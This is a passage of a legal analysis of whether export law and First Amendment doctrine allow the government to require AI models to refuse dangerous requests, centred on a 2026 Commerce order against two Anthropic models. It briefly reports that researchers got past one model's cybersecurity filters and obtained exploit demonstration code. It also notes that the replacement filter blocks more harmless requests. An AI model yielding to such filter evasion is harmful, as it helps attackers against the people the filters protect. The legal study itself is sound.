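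Under the exclusions, a scientist may post a finding for the whole world to read but may need a licence to explain an unpublished version to one foreign colleague. This arrangement protects secrets poorly, but it prevents the government from requiring a licence to publish.

### The Justice Department's advice

In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish powerful encryption methods. The State Department's rules treated encryption as a weapon, and a footnote in those rules made anyone who wanted to publish technical data responsible for getting the government's approval first.

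In May 1978, John Harmon, head of the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on legal questions, sent an opinion to President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press. Harmon concluded that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint on ideas about cryptography that scientists had developed privately. He found the standards too vague and said the rules lacked the prompt court review that *Freedman* required of film censors. He thought a narrower licensing system with those protections might be valid.

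Harmon's successor, Theodore Olson, reviewed a proposed revision of the rules in July 1981. He thought the government could require a licence from an American who helped a foreign company make weapons, but doubted it could require one from people who had no dealings with such a company and merely had reason to know that their information might go abroad. A second opinion that month raised similar objections to draft Commerce rules. The State Department removed the footnote in 1984.

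The First Amendment was only part of the reason for the exclusions. A National Academy of Sciences panel argued in 1982 that open research made the country more secure by helping its scientists work faster. President Reagan adopted much of that reasoning in a 1985 directive, which said that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible and that the government should classify any work that had to be secret.

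The Justice Department's opinions do not bind courts, but they would embarrass a government that wanted to use export law to restrict public information, because its own lawyers have advised since 1978 that such restrictions would be hard to defend.

### Edler, Karn and Chi Mak

The exclusions have also helped the government win in court, because judges are more willing to uphold controls that don't restrict publication. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a California aerospace firm had been convicted of helping French companies with a technique for making missile parts after the State Department refused it a licence. The Ninth Circuit reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial, but it upheld the law by reading it narrowly. Under that reading, the law covered only information that related significantly and directly to a specific item on the weapons list. If the information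 also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know or have reason to know that the recipient intended the prohibited use. The court found that the law, read this way, was not an unconstitutional prior restraint.

In *Karn v. Department of State* (1996), the government treated the same text differently in print and on disk. Philip Karn, an engineer, asked whether he could export a cryptography book that contained printed source code. The State Department agreed that the book was in the public domain, but then decided that a diskette holding the same source code was a weapon that required a licence. Judge Charles Richey assumed that the code was speech but ruled for the government under intermediate scrutiny, because officials were concerned about what the software could do, not any idea it expressed. The appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after responsibility for most encryption software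 had moved to the Commerce Department. The result in *Karn* differed from those in *Bernstein* and *Junger*, which concerned the same family of rules.

In *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of an engineer at a California defence contractor for conspiring to send China technical data about naval technology. Chi Mak argued that the export law violated the First Amendment. The court held that the law was content-neutral and satisfied intermediate scrutiny. The law did not cover public information, and the jury had to find that he acted wilfully.

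*Chi Mak* helps the government, but its description of the export rules as content-neutral is questionable, because officials must read what a document says about a weapon to tell whether it is technical data. Two years earlier, in *Holder*, the Supreme Court had applied a more demanding test to a law that depended on whether advice conveyed a specific skill. The facts of *Chi Mak* are also a poor guide to cases about chatbots, since secretly transferring naval documents to China resembles espionage more than publishing.

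### The printable-gun case in the Fifth Circuit

*Defense Distributed v. State Department* (2016) tested whether export law could stop an American from posting files on a public website. In May 2013, the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, to take down its pistol design while officials decided whether export law covered it. People had already downloaded the files about 100,000 times. The department reasoned that posting a file online exports it, because foreigners can access it.

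The company sued in 2015 and asked for a preliminary injunction. A federal trial judge refused, and the Fifth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The majority did not decide whether the company would probably win its First Amendment claim. It found that wrongly granting the injunction would do more harm than wrongly denying it, because nobody could recall the files once they were online, while the company could still publish them if it later won. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article, and the argument is just as hard to limit here.

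Judge Edith Jones dissented. She thought the files were speech and the State Department's demand was a content-based prior restraint that lacked the procedures *Freedman* requires. She also doubted that Congress had meant "export" to cover a domestic website merely because foreigners could visit it. Her argument resembles the Justice Department's 1978 advice, and the majority did not refute it.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018, and the Trump administration settled that summer, agreeing to let the company publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 of its legal costs. Several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due.

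The administration moved most of these files to Commerce's control in 2020 but limited the published-information exclusion for them. A gun file posted online stays under Commerce's control if it is ready for a printer or machine tool to use.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Both groups had US government funding and submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that could help someone repeat the experiments.

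The board could only advise, and the government asked the journals to follow its advice but did not order them to. Officials needed a way to give the missing details to scientists who were tracking the virus abroad. Export law made this harder because full publication fell within the exclusions, but details that researchers agreed to keep private might not, and sharing them could then require licences.

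The board reviewed revised papers in March 2012 and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Members had received new information about the risks and the work's value for monitoring outbreaks. Both papers appeared within three months.

The Netherlands treated the same kind of paper as an export. Its government told Fouchier that he needed a licence under European Union rules to send his manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, went to court, arguing that he had never needed it. In September 2013, a court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It read the exceptions for basic research and public information narrowly, and held that the work had a practical aim and went beyond methods already in print. An appeal court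 set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds because Fouchier had already received his licence, which left open whether he had needed one.

The Dutch approach would help a government that wanted to require a license for a model's laboratory advice, because it treated a new combination of known methods as controlled information. An American court would be unlikely to accept that approach for a scientific paper, since the First Amendment has no direct Dutch equivalent and the American exclusion covers research that its authors intend to publish. A chatbot's private answer is less clearly protected. Nobody is preparing it for publication, and its particular combination of facts may not have been published anywhere.

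### Two Anthropic models go offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive work.

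Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, spoke of the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and later reported that every other model it tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

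On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it exported either model to any destination or to any foreign person "wherever located". He threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

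The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce require one company to get a licence without first making a public rule. Commerce had often used such notices for computer chips bound for China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the tool was familiar but the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The firm accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the government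 some factual basis for concern, but it finds no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreigner.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so that evening it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein thought this might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models.

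Six days later, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick to explain himself. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for emerging technology, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether freely available models had the same abilities.

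The last of these questions concerns uplift, meaning what a model adds to existing tools. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls based on uplift from controls on any dangerous ability, even a common one. Anthropic's defence depended on the uplift approach. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for controlling any dangerous ability, because a government that waits for proof of a new ability may act too late. Such controls are also easier to administer, since officials need not know what every other model can do. However, they would be harder to defend as restrictions on speech, because they ignore uplift.

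### How the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

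He withdrew all the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports. Both models returned on July 1.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. An older model answers any request the filter blocks. The company acknowledged that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. It promised the government earlier access to future models and prompt reports of serious misuse. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes these as conditions of the model's return.

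The result was close to a mandated refusal. The government had used a licence requirement about foreigners, and within three weeks a model was refusing more requests from everybody, including Americans, though no statute or regulation described what it should refuse. A user who sued over a blocked request would also have faced the problem of proof that defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*.

### Whether access to a model is an export

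Export controls apply only when something crosses a border or reaches a foreign person. Rozenshtein considers three things that could count as the export: the model's weights, particular answers, and any use of the running model.

| What the licence covers | Whom it affects | The government's main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Foreign employees who handle them, and anyone abroad who gets a copy | Ordinary users never receive them |
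| Particular answers | Foreign users who ask for controlled information | The June letter named no such answers |
| All access to the model | Every foreign user | Commerce had long said that remote use of software is not an export |

A model's weights fit existing export control law best, because they are a file that someone can copy and send. The Biden administration issued a rule covering some weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. A control on weights would have left Fable 5 running, since customers send questions to Anthropic's servers and receive answers, not the weights.

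The June letter required a licence for "release of the model" to foreign nationals. *Harvard Law Review* considers it "a considerable stretch" to call ordinary use a release. In a 2016 rule, Commerce explained that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology itself. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce also said in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked that power.

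Commerce could answer that a user can extract much of the knowledge in a model through distillation, in which a rival sends the model vast numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. *Harvard Law Review* responds with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is a good one, because it is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should make every question from a foreigner an export.

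### Answers as controlled technology

Rozenshtein's suggestion about individual answers matters more for a refusal rule. The Commerce Department's definition of technology covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and he thinks this arguably includes some of what a model writes. If a model explained to a user in another country how to produce a controlled toxin, the user would receive the explanation itself, so the law would not need to treat the user as having received the model.

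*Harvard Law Review* agrees that this theory avoids the dispute over release but doubts that the theory can justify the June order. Lutnick's letter imposed controls on two named models without identifying which answers were dangerous or which controlled items they related to, and most of the answers did not yet exist. Rozenshtein also thought that a ban on all foreign access would need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers.

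A licence for particular answers would have a more limited effect. A foreign student could still ask how a pathogen causes disease, because the answer is in textbooks. Laboratory troubleshooting for a weapon is the best candidate for control, at least if it concerns a listed pathogen and goes beyond published methods. The exploit code in the third sample request is harder to classify. Commerce's cyber rules mainly cover the technology for developing intrusion software and the tools for creating, delivering or controlling it. They also allow for defensive research. An agent told to break into a system may do so without giving the user any technology.

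Export law is easier to defend than an output ban because it already separates private technical help from publication. In *Edler*, the Ninth Circuit upheld such controls on technical help to known foreign companies. But an AI developer would have to apply them to millions of conversations, using software to decide for each answer whether the information was controlled, whether it was already public and whether the user was foreign. A developer that was unsure would probably refuse everyone, so the law's exclusions would do little for users.

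### The Legion LegalTech suit

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose that makes software for lawyers, sued over the June order before Anthropic did, filing in federal court in Washington on June 23. The company had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. It asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act.

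Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of the reason for an injunction. No court appears to have ruled on Legion's claims, so Commerce's reading of "release" remains untested in court.

The suit was also harder to win because the 2018 Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the statute under which people usually challenge federal agencies. Legion had to show that the order exceeded Commerce's powers or violated the Constitution, and showing that it was unreasonable would not have been enough. The First Amendment could therefore matter more in a future case than in this one, where the public argument was mostly about the wording of the export rules.

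Legion's complaint also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", a term from sanctions law. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block dealings with foreign countries during a declared emergency, but the Berman Amendment of 1988 bars him from using it to restrict trade in books, films and other information. Congress later extended the protection to every format. Two federal judges relied on the amendment in 2020 when they blocked parts of President Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok.

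The argument has two weaknesses. The Berman Amendment limits the sanctions statute, while Lutnick relied on the 2018 export Act, which has no equivalent provision. The Treasury Department also reads the amendment as protecting only works that are complete at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot composes its answer after the user asks. A court might reject that reading, since it would also leave an author's next article unprotected. But if the government used sanctions law to restrict a model's answers, it would have to argue that the Berman Amendment doesn't protect them, and the TikTok rulings suggest it could lose.

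### EFF's objection

EFF, which fought the encryption controls of the 1990s, argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns. It says that people need good software to communicate and fix security flaws, and that export controls are especially open to abuse when officials impose them unilaterally and without clear standards. It pointed out that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary review.

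The objection to the procedure is stronger than the comparison with encryption. Bernstein wanted to publish his own code, whereas Anthropic kept Fable 5's weights private and sold access to the model. But the June letter set no deadline for a decision, required no judge's approval and let Lutnick change the terms as he wished. If providing a model's answers is protected speech, *Freedman* forbids those defects. They would matter less if a court saw the order as a control on a hacking tool.

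EFF also said the administration might have been punishing Anthropic for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Courts have since disagreed about that dispute. Judge Lin found unlawful retaliation in August, but a split appeals panel in Washington accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons in a parallel case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither ruling decided whether the export order was retaliation. Amazon's report gave Commerce a reason to act that was unrelated to Anthropic's opinions, but it does not explain why Commerce did not restrict comparable models.

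### Whether export law could require refusals at home

Export law regulates recipients by nationality, but people of any nationality could carry out a biological attack. An American citizen in Ohio would not need an export licence to receive the laboratory troubleshooting in the second sample request, while a French vaccine researcher in Boston might need one for the same help. As a domestic safety rule, export law therefore misses many dangerous people and burdens many harmless ones.

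The government could rely on companies to withhold the information from everyone, as Anthropic did. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the order focused on foreigners probably because it used the only legal tool immediately available. That explanation may be fair, but it would hurt the government in court. Judges have tolerated export controls largely because they concern foreign affairs and foreign recipients. If the government admitted using them to limit what Americans could learn, it would have a hard time asking for the same deference.

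Checking nationality would reduce the effect on Americans but would be expensive and intrusive. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a company's internal tools may send requests to a model without any employee logging in to it. An employer would need to know which foreign workers were responsible for each request. People would also have to prove their citizenship before reading an answer, a heavier burden than returning the postcard in *Lamont*. Foreigners who live in the United States generally have First Amendment rights, so the deemed-export rule can restrict protected listeners even when it works as written.

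The exclusion for public information creates a different gap because, while it rightly protects textbook answers, it may also exempt an open-weight model once anyone can download it. Export law would then restrict models on company servers, which a developer can still monitor and correct, more than copies that nobody can recall. Congress could remove the exclusion for dangerous models, as the Trump administration did for printable guns, but that would bring back the prior restraint that Harmon warned against in 1978.

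Export law could more safely require refusals to known foreign recipients. For example, a rule might forbid a developer to give a foreign person unpublished help with a listed pathogen when it knows, or has reason to know, that the person is working on a weapon. Such a rule would follow *Edler* closely and not restrict ordinary science. It would require few refusals, because developers seldom know this much about their users. A general duty to refuse Americans as well would need a separate statute.

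## How strictly a court would review the law

In *Chi Mak*, the Ninth Circuit called the export rules content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. A court reviewing a law that requires AI models to refuse would also have to choose a level of scrutiny, and that choice often decides the case. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a federal law on internet pornography and kept it blocked, because filtering software on home computers might protect children with less effect on adults. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas law with a similar aim and upheld the law, although parents could still install filters.

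### Why an output ban looks content-based

A court first looks at the statute's text. If the text singles out speech for its subject or message, the law is content-based. A law whose text does not do this is still content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what people say.

The leading case is *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). An Arizona church had no building, so it put up signs giving the time and place of its next service. The town allowed political signs to be much larger and stay up far longer than signs directing people to an event. The Supreme Court held that these rules were content-based because they depended on what a sign said. It didn't matter that the town had no objection to the church's message, or that the rules favoured no side in a debate.

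The sample output ban is content-based in the same way, because someone has to read a model's answer to decide whether it contains "instructions for making a biological weapon". The legislature's good motive would not change the level of scrutiny.

However, a law is not content-based merely because officials must read the speech to apply it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Court treated a billboard rule as content-neutral even though officials had to read each sign to learn whether it advertised something on the same premises. Officials used the sign's content only to determine location, whereas the output ban restricts speech because of its subject.

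A law can also raise First Amendment concerns by singling out certain speakers, as in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Data companies bought pharmacy records of what each doctor prescribed so that drug makers could tailor their sales pitches. Vermont banned selling or using the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but allowed other uses, such as research. The Court struck down the law because it disfavoured marketing and the companies that did it. A rule that forbids AI models to provide information that websites and textbooks may provide also singles out one source. The government could answer that a model tailors its help to each user, which a textbook cannot do.

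### Laws aimed at conduct or function

The government's oldest basis for seeking intermediate scrutiny is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien burned his draft card to protest against the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under a law against destroying draft cards. It said that the government may restrict conduct that includes expression if it has the power to pass the law, the law furthers an important interest, that interest is unrelated to suppressing expression, and the restriction is no greater than the interest requires. The government wanted intact cards so that the draft would run smoothly, regardless of what message someone meant to send by burning one.

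A ban on laboratory advice would have difficulty meeting the third condition, because the government's interest depends on communication. It fears what a reader will learn from the advice. The government might argue that a later attack is a side effect of the speech, but the Court rejected a similar argument in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992). A Georgia county's ordinance had allowed higher permit fees for marches that needed more policing, and the Court held that listeners' reactions are not a content-neutral reason to regulate speech. An agent's intrusion is different because it does damage without anyone learning anything.

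Exploit code falls between these examples. *Corley* supports intermediate scrutiny if a statute defines the forbidden code by what it makes a computer do. That reasoning doesn't extend easily to prose, because under *Reed*, defining speech by its "function or purpose" can be a subtle way of regulating content.

Minnesota is nevertheless making a version of the function argument about AI output. Its ban on "nudified" images makes a company liable each time it lets a user create one, with fines of up to $500,000. *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* (Kosseff, 2026) describes this as strict liability, meaning the company's state of mind is irrelevant.

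The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the ban regulates whether a tool may have a certain feature. xAI calls its image generator a "tool", and the state says the pictures are users' content. The state also argues that the law needs to pass only intermediate scrutiny because it targets the harmful use of nudity regardless of any idea in the picture.

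The obvious weakness in this argument is that the forbidden feature is the ability to produce pictures with a particular content, and somebody has to look at a picture to know whether it shows an "intimate part". A legislature could describe almost any censorship of software this way, for example by banning a "feature" that writes criticism of the governor. Minnesota's strongest point is the narrower one that some nudified images are child pornography or obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. There is no comparable category of unprotected speech for weapons information.

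The courts have not resolved the dispute. The Justice Department backed xAI in August (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused an injunction without deciding the First Amendment question (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). He found that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing nudified images (as quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). In October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold without explaining why, and its review was still under way in early November. If that court decides how strictly to review the law, its ruling will be the best available guide to how judges would treat an output ban.

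### Laws aimed at product design

A legislature can also describe its law as a rule about how companies build a product. The most relevant test is the challenge to California's SB 976, which restricts "addictive" social media feeds for children. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit let the feed rules take effect but blocked a provision on hiding the number of "likes" under a post. According to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, the court found that the likes provision was content-based and failed strict scrutiny because California could have encouraged websites to offer voluntary filters instead.

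TikTok, Meta and Google then challenged the rules on personalised feeds themselves, arguing that these burdened both their own speech and their users'. In August, Judge Davila (2026) refused to block the rules (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*).

A court might divide a safeguards duty along the same lines as in that case. Requirements to protect model weights from theft, test agents or keep records apply regardless of a model's output, so they resemble rules about how a feed works. A requirement that the model leave out a particular explanation resembles the provision on likes. If a court can treat removing the number of likes from a screen as a content restriction, the government is unlikely to avoid strict scrutiny by calling an omitted explanation a design choice.

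### TikTok v. Garland and Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

Two Supreme Court decisions from 2025 show that laws with large effects on speech can now survive intermediate scrutiny. *TikTok v. Garland* concerned a federal law that would shut down the video app, which about 170 million Americans used, in the United States unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and upheld the law without a dissent.

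The Court found the TikTok law content-neutral because Congress wanted to stop China from collecting users' personal data, a reason unrelated to anything on the app. The government had also argued that China might covertly manipulate what users saw, which TikTok said was a concern about content. The Court avoided that dispute by finding that Congress would have passed the law for the data reason alone. It also accepted that Congress could single out TikTok because of the app's size and foreign control.

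The TikTok decision would help a government defend a release licence that concerned stolen weights or agents that break into networks. It would help much less if a regulator refused a licence because a model explained biology too well, since that reason depends on the content of the model's answers. A government with both reasons could try to show that its concern about conduct was enough to justify the refusal. Even that argument could fail, because Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the TikTok law was valid but had "serious reservations" about calling it content-neutral.

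*Paxton* is more useful for a law about access to particular information. Texas required commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material was sexual and harmful to minors. The law depended on content, but the Court applied intermediate scrutiny by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect a minor's access to material that is obscene for minors, that a state may use ordinary means to prevent that access, and that the resulting burden on adults is incidental. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law depended on content and burdened speech that adults had a right to see.

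A legislature could imitate Texas's age-verification law by requiring developers to verify a user's laboratory credentials before a model troubleshoots work on a dangerous pathogen. Professional researchers, like adults in Texas, could then get their answers after a check. Unlike age, however, a lack of criminal intent can't be proved. A credential check would also deny the information altogether to a curious amateur without a laboratory, while every adult can pass an age check.

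The comparison to *Paxton* also assumes that some users have no right to the information. A court might accept that about a person planning an attack, whose request is part of a crime, but it would be hard to show that everyone without credentials lacks that right. *Paxton* does not support an output ban that makes a model refuse all users, because such a ban includes no check that would let lawful users through.

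### Advice given as a service

Developers sell their models' help, often by subscription, so a government might argue that it is regulating a service rather than speech. The main obstacle to that argument is *Chiles v. Salazar*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on March 31, 2026. The Court held that the lower courts had not applied "sufficiently rigorous" scrutiny to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy and sent the case back. It confirmed that professional speech is not a separate category with weaker protection.

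Colorado had pointed to malpractice law, which already lets patients recover damages for bad advice. Gorsuch replied for the majority that such suits require strict proof that a breach of duty caused an injury, which leaves room for protected speech. Colorado's law threatened a counsellor's licence simply for expressing a view. By analogy, a developer would have a stronger First Amendment objection to a penalty for a forbidden answer that hurt nobody than to damages for a proven injury.

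The government still has two arguments after *Chiles*. The first is that laboratory advice for a weapon is closely connected to a crime, whereas the counsellor's advice was not. This argument works for the user who has revealed a plan but not for the vaccine researcher.

The other argument is that a weapons rule favours no viewpoint. Kagan's separate opinion left room for that argument, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined it, as Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026) reported. They and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented, may be open to a lower level of review for viewpoint-neutral restrictions on advice. The other six justices joined an opinion that repeats *Reed*'s general rule that regulating speech by subject is enough to trigger strict scrutiny.

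### xAI's cases in California and Colorado

Besides its Minnesota suit, xAI has brought two cases that test how strictly courts review AI laws. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels it to speak.

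Courts use three tests for such laws, as Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. Under the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, a law on commercial speech, such as advertising, must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The *Zauderer* test is easier still to pass and applies to factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial government interest.

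On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block AB 2013. He thought the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare models. He might have been willing to call them factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising. He could not yet tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. According to MLex (2026), he found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood.

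xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Supporters of the law were still filing briefs in July, including the Knight Institute, whose *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) brief stresses the public's need for information about AI systems. No decision on the appeal appears to have followed, and AB 2013 remains in force.

The Colorado case has produced even less law. In April 2026, xAI challenged SB 24-205, which would have required precautions against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning treatment that disfavours people because of traits such as race or sex. The company said the statute compelled speech, discriminated by content and viewpoint, and burdened its users' speech, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. xAI based its viewpoint argument on the law's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs, according to the Civil Rights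 Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side but relied on equal protection, not free speech.

On April 27, a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*). Colorado repealed the law before any such ruling. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the replacement, signed on May 14, regulates automated decisions about consumers and will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it. No court appears to have ruled on the First Amendment claims.

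### What the xAI cases mean for weapons information

Bernal's ruling gives little support for applying lower scrutiny to a refusal rule, because AB 2013 requires a company to describe its product, while a refusal rule removes some of the information its product provides. A model's answer about a pathogen is not advertising, and charging for it does not make it commercial speech, just as a newspaper keeps full protection when it charges readers.

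The ruling matters more for the published safety plans that California, New York and Illinois require. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a law that made online services report risks to children. The court objected that companies had "to opine on and mitigate the risk" of harmful content. A developer could raise the same objection to a plan for catastrophic risk. The states could reply that the plan concerns the company's own product and physical dangers, and that the Ninth Circuit has suggested a law may require companies to disclose existing policies. A state would have a stronger case if it asked what tests a company runs than if it made the company adopt the state's opinion of the danger.

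The Colorado dispute is a more distant comparison. xAI claimed that the state was imposing one side of a debate about discrimination, but a rule against helping with biological weapons imposes no comparable opinion. Only xAI's claim about burdens on users' speech would apply directly, because a user who is refused an answer loses information whatever the law's subject.

### Probable levels for the five kinds of law

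The table gives the most likely level of review for a law that a court treats as affecting speech. Restrictions on an agent's intrusion would normally face only rational-basis review under any of the five, because the intrusion is not speech.

| Kind of law | Probable level | Strongest contrary argument |
|---|---|---|
| Output ban | Strict for written advice, intermediate for exploit code defined by what it does | The forbidden answers are closely connected with crimes |
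| Assistance offence | Rational basis where the helper knows of a particular plan | The offence punishes teaching because of its content |
| Safeguards duty | Intermediate on its face, strict where it penalises a model's advice | It regulates product safety in every application |
| Release licence | Intermediate if approval depends on security and agents' conduct, strict if it depends on answers | Every licence for a model that produces text is a licence for speech |
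| Export licence | Intermediate for private transfers to foreign recipients | Officials must read the information to decide whether the rule covers it |

Under *Reed*, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny to the output ban's limits on prose, because most of the users whose requests would be refused have no connection with a crime. A challenger could also seek strict scrutiny of the exploit-code provision if it covered explanations of a flaw as well as working programs.

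The assistance offence avoids most of this difficulty by requiring knowledge. If a person knows that the recipient plans an attack and helps anyway, the First Amendment probably does not protect the help under *Giboney*. The contrary argument relies on *Holder*, where the Court applied more than intermediate scrutiny to a ban on specialised advice. But the help in *Holder* was for peaceful activities, and the law forbade it because of who received it.

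The level of scrutiny is hardest to predict for the safeguards duty, because the sample wording mentions no subject of speech and covers many precautions that don't affect a model's answers. That breadth should help the government in a facial challenge. It would help less after a regulator fined a company because its chatbot had explained a laboratory step, since under *Chiles* a court focuses on what the law restricts in the case at hand.

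If the law required a licence to release a model, the level of scrutiny would depend on the regulator's reasons for refusing one. A developer could object that officials cannot separate a model's abilities from its answers, and that objection is persuasive for biology. It is weaker for hacking agents, because officials can test what a model does to a computer without judging anything it tells a person. Even under intermediate scrutiny, the licence would still have to satisfy the separate rules on prior restraint.

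Under *Chi Mak*, courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to an export licence requirement. However, the Ninth Circuit decided *Chi Mak* three years before *Reed*, and a developer could argue that a rule covering "technology" for producing a listed toxin is plainly based on subject matter.

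## Whether the government could prove need and fit

If a developer persuaded a court to apply strict scrutiny, the government could still win by proving that the law was necessary and closely fitted to the danger. Its interest in preventing mass deaths is beyond dispute, so the parties would argue over how much a model adds to what an attacker can already find, and how many lawful users would lose answers in order to keep information from a few attackers.

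### Two standards of proof

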